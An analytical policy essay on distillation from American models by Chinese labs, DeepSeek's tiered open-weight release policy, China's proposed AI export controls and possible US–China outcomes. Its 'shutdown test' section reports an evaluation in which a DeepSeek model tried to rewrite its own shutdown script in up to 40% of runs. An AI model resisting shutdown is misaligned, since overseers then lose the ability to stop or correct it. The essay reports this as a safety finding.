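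Distillation partly makes up for the chip shortage, because when a Chinese lab pays for an answer from Claude, an American data centre does the computing. Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation too, because a lab needs advanced chips to use the answers at scale. They do, but the effect is probably small for a set of a few thousand examples.

Chinese labs also have ways around the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because most of the trade is hidden. Lambert points out that banned access to a model is much easier to arrange than tens of thousands of smuggled chips, which a lab also has to install and power.

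Huawei's chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into technical problems and gone back to training on Nvidia's. In January 2026, Z.ai released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware, but the model was far smaller than GLM-5.2. Huawei's chips can help even if labs use them only to run models for customers, because that frees Nvidia chips for training.

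Washington announced further limits on chip sales in November 2026. But Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the H200, so American policy is not the only reason Chinese labs are short of computing power. If Beijing will accept slower progress to support a domestic chip industry, it may also tolerate a temporary loss of access to American models.

### Ideas that need no access

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the labs with the most computing power make most of the notable discoveries, such as scaling laws and reasoning models. If that is right, Chinese labs depend on American research even when they distil nothing. But they can often learn from an announcement that a method works, then work out the details themselves. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published how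 it had trained the model. Withholding a model is therefore better at preventing other labs from distilling its answers than at hiding the main idea behind it, especially if the company publishes impressive scores.

Chinese labs also invent their own methods, such as GRPO, and learn from each other's open models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate progress that China could sustain alone, with its own computing power, talent and data, from progress that depends on the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training tasks and the help Chinese researchers get from using American models. They focus on distillation because it may matter a great deal and seems relatively easy to fix. The help from ordinary use could be just as important. For example, a Chinese engineer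 might use Claude to write training code, and a count of distilled tokens would not include that benefit.

### Findings that would show an effect

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from current American models and once without, and measure how much more computing power the second version needs to reach the same score. A research group that publishes its training recipe, such as the Olmo 3 team, could do this at a modest scale. If the second version needed 10% more computing power, a lab whose computing power doubled every nine months would lose about five weeks. If it needed three times as much, the lab would lose about 14 months. Repeating the test with year-old American models as teachers would show whether withholding only the newest models matters.

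GLM-5.3 followed Claude Mythos Preview by about five months. That gap is within the range AISI found for hacking models that were on sale, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public doesn't seem to have slowed Z.ai much. However, the two models may not be equally capable, and Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 in the meantime. More cases would make the effect of withholding clearer, particularly ones in which every American lab withheld its best model for at least six months.

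Comparing skills would also help show why Chinese models fell behind. Lambert notes that developers can now use the outputs of many models to teach a new model mathematics, while in February Claude still had an unusual advantage in long tasks that require tools. If Chinese models fell further behind on those tasks after a long restriction but kept pace in mathematics, a likely cause would be the loss of American models' outputs for training. A chip shortage should slow progress in both skills.

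## Whether China will restrict its own open releases

By December 2026, not every Chinese laboratory was still publishing its best models, although most forecasts about open-weight models assume that these releases will continue. Alibaba had kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, Z.ai was doing more safety work before publishing GLM-5.4, and DeepSeek had set out conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. The Chinese government had also proposed export controls on some AI technology. But strong releases continued, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the government's proposal.

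### What DeepSeek's policy requires

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December, which the company took down within a day, begins with a commitment to open weights. According to the copies that 观察者网 describes, DeepSeek doesn't regard openness itself as a risk. It argues that published weights speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and make users less dependent on a single supplier.

Hosting a model and publishing its weights need separate approvals, so a model can pass for DeepSeek's website and API but fail for download. The policy covers four risk areas:

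- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could carry out large-scale attacks.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or people who make major decisions.
- **Loss of control:** whether people could become unable to steer, modify or shut down the model reliably.

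These areas closely match the four in the EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models, and DeepSeek and the code both use the term "systemic risk". In August, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of such models, so DeepSeek may have written the policy partly with European regulators in mind.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They then assign the model a tier, from L1 (weaker than the strongest open-weight model) to L3 (at the frontier). For L2 models, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release before publishing the weights. 智东西 adds that the company prioritizes safeguards that still work after publication.

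DeepSeek's flagship models will probably usually be in L2. A lab that publishes an ambitious new model normally hopes it will be the best one available for download. If the model is the best in even one of the four areas, it can't be in L1 in that area.

DeepSeek has to document the safety margin for an L3 model, but only internally. The red lines follow a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which considers where people use a model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. A model might cross a red line, for example, if it let a small group without scientific training make a dangerous virus. ChinaTechNews says DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis, so outsiders might learn that a margin exists but not how large it is.

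If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. The policy also separates the people who test models from those who manage releases. That is better than having a product team evaluate its own model, but the committee's regular members still work for DeepSeek, which has a stake in the decision.

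Publishing any such policy is a change for DeepSeek. DIGITIMES reported in September 2025 that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks but had not published the details. Experts thought Chinese companies kept such information private to avoid damaging market confidence.

### The shutdown test

Eight days before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 that DeepSeek had commissioned. With the provider's guardrails on, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time, down from 40% without them. If the runs were otherwise alike, the guardrails prevented about 70% of the attempts.

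The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who download the weights. Both figures may overstate how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use, because testers usually design shutdown tests to bring out the behaviour. The result still supports DeepSeek's decision to test open-weight candidates without filters, because testing only the hosted service would have made the model look much safer than the downloadable version is.

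DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 13 August, according to *连续多周包揽全球开源模型调用量排名前两席 开源，浙产大模型向世界敞开大门* (施, 2026), so users could have been running it for more than three months before they saw Concordia's findings. Under the new policy, this kind of testing takes place before a model is published.

The shutdown result also exposes a weakness in the tiers. Many models can edit a script, so the test mainly measures whether a model is inclined to interfere. 刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that tends to do so. But the tiers compare abilities, so a model with ordinary abilities and a strong tendency to resist shutdown could be placed in L1. It would still have to pass a safety evaluation, but its release would not need the ethics committee's approval.

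### If American models leave the comparison

DeepSeek's tiers depend on the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models available through an API, both of which change over time. If an American laboratory withholds its best model, the closed reference point can fall, which can move the same DeepSeek model from L2 to L3 and subject it to stricter conditions. This depends on which closed models count. 刘 includes frontier models in "controlled channels", such as websites and APIs. A model that only vetted partners can query is arguably in a controlled channel too, so it may still count.

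Counting withheld models could change how a Chinese model is classified. On the hacking test ExploitBench, the withheld Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5, which was on sale, scored 40.7%. Suppose DeepSeek had a new model that scored 45%, well above the open-weight models of the time. It would be in L2 if Mythos Preview counted and in L3 if only models on general sale did. A secret American model could not count, because DeepSeek would have no score to compare. It is less clear whether a suspended model, such as Fable 5 in June, should count, because its published scores remain but nobody can use it.

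A move from L2 to L3 would not necessarily stop a release. An L2 model already needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, so L3's safety-margin requirement matters most when a model is close to a red line. Withholding an American model could also affect the analysis, because DeepSeek has to record how much risk a release would add to what already exists, and that amount rises if attackers have fewer alternatives.

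Short delays to American releases probably wouldn't move DeepSeek's models into L3. If Chinese models trail by four to eight months, delaying every American release by two months would narrow the gap to two to six months, and most DeepSeek flagships would remain in L2. To move them into L3, the delay would have to last about as long as the gap, unless DeepSeek was unusually strong in one risk area. If DeepSeek also relied on American models for training data, the delay would slow its progress and it would take longer to reach L3.

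A long withdrawal could even place the same model in two tiers. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 75, the best closed model still on sale scores 70, and DeepSeek's new model scores 72. DeepSeek's model would fit L1 because it is weaker than the best open-weight model, but it would also fit L3 because it is stronger than the best closed model. Treating it as L1 would make sense, since anyone can already download a stronger model, but a cautious committee could choose L3. Any model that scored above 75 would go straight to L3.

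American officials may have considered a similar test based on Chinese models. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* (2026) discusses a Washington Post report from July that the government and industry were exploring using leading Chinese open models as a reference point. According to a secondary summary, American models no stronger than those models could have had a simpler release process. The commentary cautions that public evidence doesn't support the broader claim that American models would be barred from surpassing Chinese ones.

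If both countries used such tests, the least cautious developer could in effect set the standard for everyone. Suppose Moonshot published a model that scored 75 when the previous best had scored 70. American developers could then publish models scoring up to 75 with a lighter review, and DeepSeek could treat anything below 75 as L1. DeepSeek's policy partly guards against this by requiring an estimate of a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

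### Xi's speech and Beijing's incentives

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision to continue open releases whatever the risks. Webster disagrees, because the second of Xi's four views on AI development was about risk awareness, security and controllability. Xi ended the speech by calling for better measures to prevent loss of control.

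Webster traces the phrase about open source to a 2017 government plan, which predates today's language models. He concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. This seems right, since a leader who had settled the question would have little need to stress both in the same speech.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead officials to stop open releases. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to reach many people in China would still have to go through closely monitored platforms. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for restrictions. The officials who allowed Kimi K3 evidently didn't consider that danger too great, but they could quickly change their minds if someone used a Chinese model in a serious attack on a Chinese bank or power company.

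Past Chinese policy also suggests that success could bring tighter control. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the government uses technology to promote growth when it feels behind and reasserts control when it feels strong. If so, American restrictions that left Chinese models as the best available could encourage Beijing to restrict them. The evidence since then is mixed, because DeepSeek's success in January 2025 restored official confidence but open releases continued for almost two years.

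Local governments also have reasons to keep models open. Zhejiang province, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, mentions open source six times in its latest five-year plan, and 施 describes a medical company there that built a health assistant from two Qwen models. By August, the province had completed filings for 90 generative AI services, some of them built on Qwen or DeepSeek. Closing the weights would hurt the companies that build on these models unless the developers offered them private copies, and each copy would increase the chance of a leak.

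### What developers already have to file

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities. The rules don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Publishing weights alone therefore doesn't require a filing, although running a public chatbot on them usually does.

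The filing system still gives officials influence over what developers publish. A company that needs approval for its chatbot has good reason to listen if the same authorities informally ask it to delay an open release. According to an article on MEXC, rejected applicants often receive little explanation, so a company may find it hard to tell whether its open releases contributed to a rejection.

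### The October export proposal

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the others concern medicine and solar power. The proposal excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

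谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, give the ministry's explanation of how the controls would treat each way of taking an AI technology abroad.

| How a restricted AI technology goes abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Foreigners run a light version on their own devices | Outside the controls |
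| A developer publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| A developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| A developer installs it locally abroad in other cases | Inside the controls |

The proposal would therefore restrict private copies for foreign customers more tightly than copies released to everyone. That would be strange if the main aim were to stop dangerous models from spreading. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) say the alarmed reaction is overblown because of the automatic licences. People they trust suggest that the aim could be to prevent deals such as the sale of the AI start-up Manus to Meta, which Beijing blocked in April. The notice gives this some support, because it requires companies to register before a listed technology comes under foreign ownership or control.

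But developers would still need a licence to publish, even if it were granted automatically. American export rules exclude published weights altogether, whereas the Chinese proposal excludes only technology that is already public and treats a new open release as an export. Officials could later slow a release by replacing the automatic licence with an ordinary one. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

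The list of prohibited technologies could matter more than the licences. It includes AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted vulnerability discovery is only restricted. A strong general model may be able to do both. If officials decided that such a model contained the prohibited technology, an automatic licence would presumably not help, since China doesn't license prohibited exports. How easily they could reach that decision depends on the technical definitions. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) interprets the draft as aimed at the highest-ranked models, which also most concern American competitors.

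The public could comment until 15 November, but one part of the notice applied immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export a listed technology, including when they license it for use abroad. Releasing a model under an MIT licence arguably licenses it for use abroad. However, the registration form seems to be meant for private deals, because companies must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, and an open release has no particular recipient and usually no price.

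In 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says the revision is meant to prevent technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly, and that it targets no particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead presents the proposal as part of China's competition with Washington. Both could be true, since the same controls would let Beijing keep dangerous tools from criminals and valuable technology from the US.

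### Why a company would publish or stop

Webster thinks open releases have brought Chinese start-ups attention, investment and skilled staff. They also suit companies with too few chips to both serve every customer and train new models. DeepSeek's pricing is consistent with such a shortage. In August, it charged 9 yuan per million output tokens for V4 Flash at busy times and half that at quiet times, which encourages customers to move work to the quiet times.

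The main commercial reason to stop releasing open weights is that other companies can sell access to the model without paying for its development. How much a developer would gain by closing a model depends on its competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers buy 100 units of a model's output, 30 from its developer and 70 from other hosts. If no equally good open model exists, closing the weights might bring half of the other hosts' customers to the developer, raising its sales to 65 units. If a competitor publishes an equally good model, most of those customers will switch to it, and the developer might sell only 35 units while losing the publicity of an open release.

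No Chinese laboratory wants to be the first to stop releasing its models openly while the others continue, but once several have stopped, the rest have more to gain by following. A government restriction on all of them would remove the disadvantage of going first, so some companies might not oppose it strongly. Alibaba can more easily stop early because it also sells cloud computing and can keep publishing smaller models to attract developers.

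In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open weights a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence and finds that "the monetization phase has begun". Qwen4-Max fits that account, but Moonshot published its flagship the same month, so the companies don't seem to be following a single timetable. The committee also compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. The comparison fits hosted models better than downloaded ones, which keep working if their developer stops publishing.

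American restrictions on Chinese models also reduce what Chinese developers gain by publishing them. In October, the Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to Brand and Lambert. They note that the order's effect on derivative models is unclear. If American companies avoid those derivatives to be safe, DeepSeek will gain less influence from each open release.

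### Contacts with Washington

The US and China have discussed AI safety without agreeing on open weights. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This narrow agreement covered something neither side wanted to delegate to a machine, and it did not require any company to change what it publishes.

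Notice 48, which contains the October export proposal, came out the month after the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. Neither the notice nor the ministry's explanation of it mentions an agreement with Washington. The ministry says China wants dialogue with all countries about the spread of AI and the loss of control over it, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. It also promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for purposes such as training and shared rules.

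An agreement on open weights would be easier to verify than most proposals to control the pace of frontier AI development. Secret training runs are hard to detect, but a company that published weights in breach of an agreement would do so publicly, so inspectors could notice without access to its data centres. Someone could still leak the weights or post them anonymously, and the two governments would have to agree on a test for which models are too dangerous. Biology, where Amodei sees some room for cooperation, may be the best place to start.

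Agreeing on terms would be much harder. A ban on publishing frontier weights would take away one of China's main ways of winning foreign users, while OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best models closed. Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as access to better chips, which Washington is trying to limit. Other countries would also have to join, or a company in France or the United Arab Emirates could publish models comparable to those the Chinese laboratories had held back.

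### Three possible outcomes

If China keeps publishing its best models, an American restriction mostly delays access to similar models. Anyone with the hardware could download one about four to eight months later, or later still if the restriction also slowed Chinese training. Defenders would have those months to prepare. American developers of closed models would face cheap open competition soon after each release.

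If China restricts open releases of its best models, foreign customers could still use them through APIs, which the proposed controls don't cover. But customers who chose Chinese models so that nobody could cut them off would lose that protection for new models. American open-weight developers would gain the most. Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind the best Chinese open model in early December, so American models could soon lead the open market if Chinese open releases stopped. Criminals would have to rely on older downloads, smuggled copies or hosted services that can ban them.

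Coordination between the United States and China would reduce the risk more than either country could alone, since each could restrict its own models without losing users to the other. But it would also keep capable new models from universities and small companies that can't get vetted access. I think a broad agreement is unlikely in the next year, given the dispute over chips and the lack of public progress on open weights.

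In the meantime, Chinese laboratories seem most likely to publish some models' weights immediately and delay others. For delayed releases, they would sell access to a new flagship model first and publish its weights months later, after testing it and earning some revenue, as Z.ai plans to do with GLM-5.4. If they waited six months after launching a hosted model to publish its weights, the best open-weight models would trail the frontier by about 10 to 14 months instead of four to eight, though the best Chinese hosted models would be no further behind than they are now.
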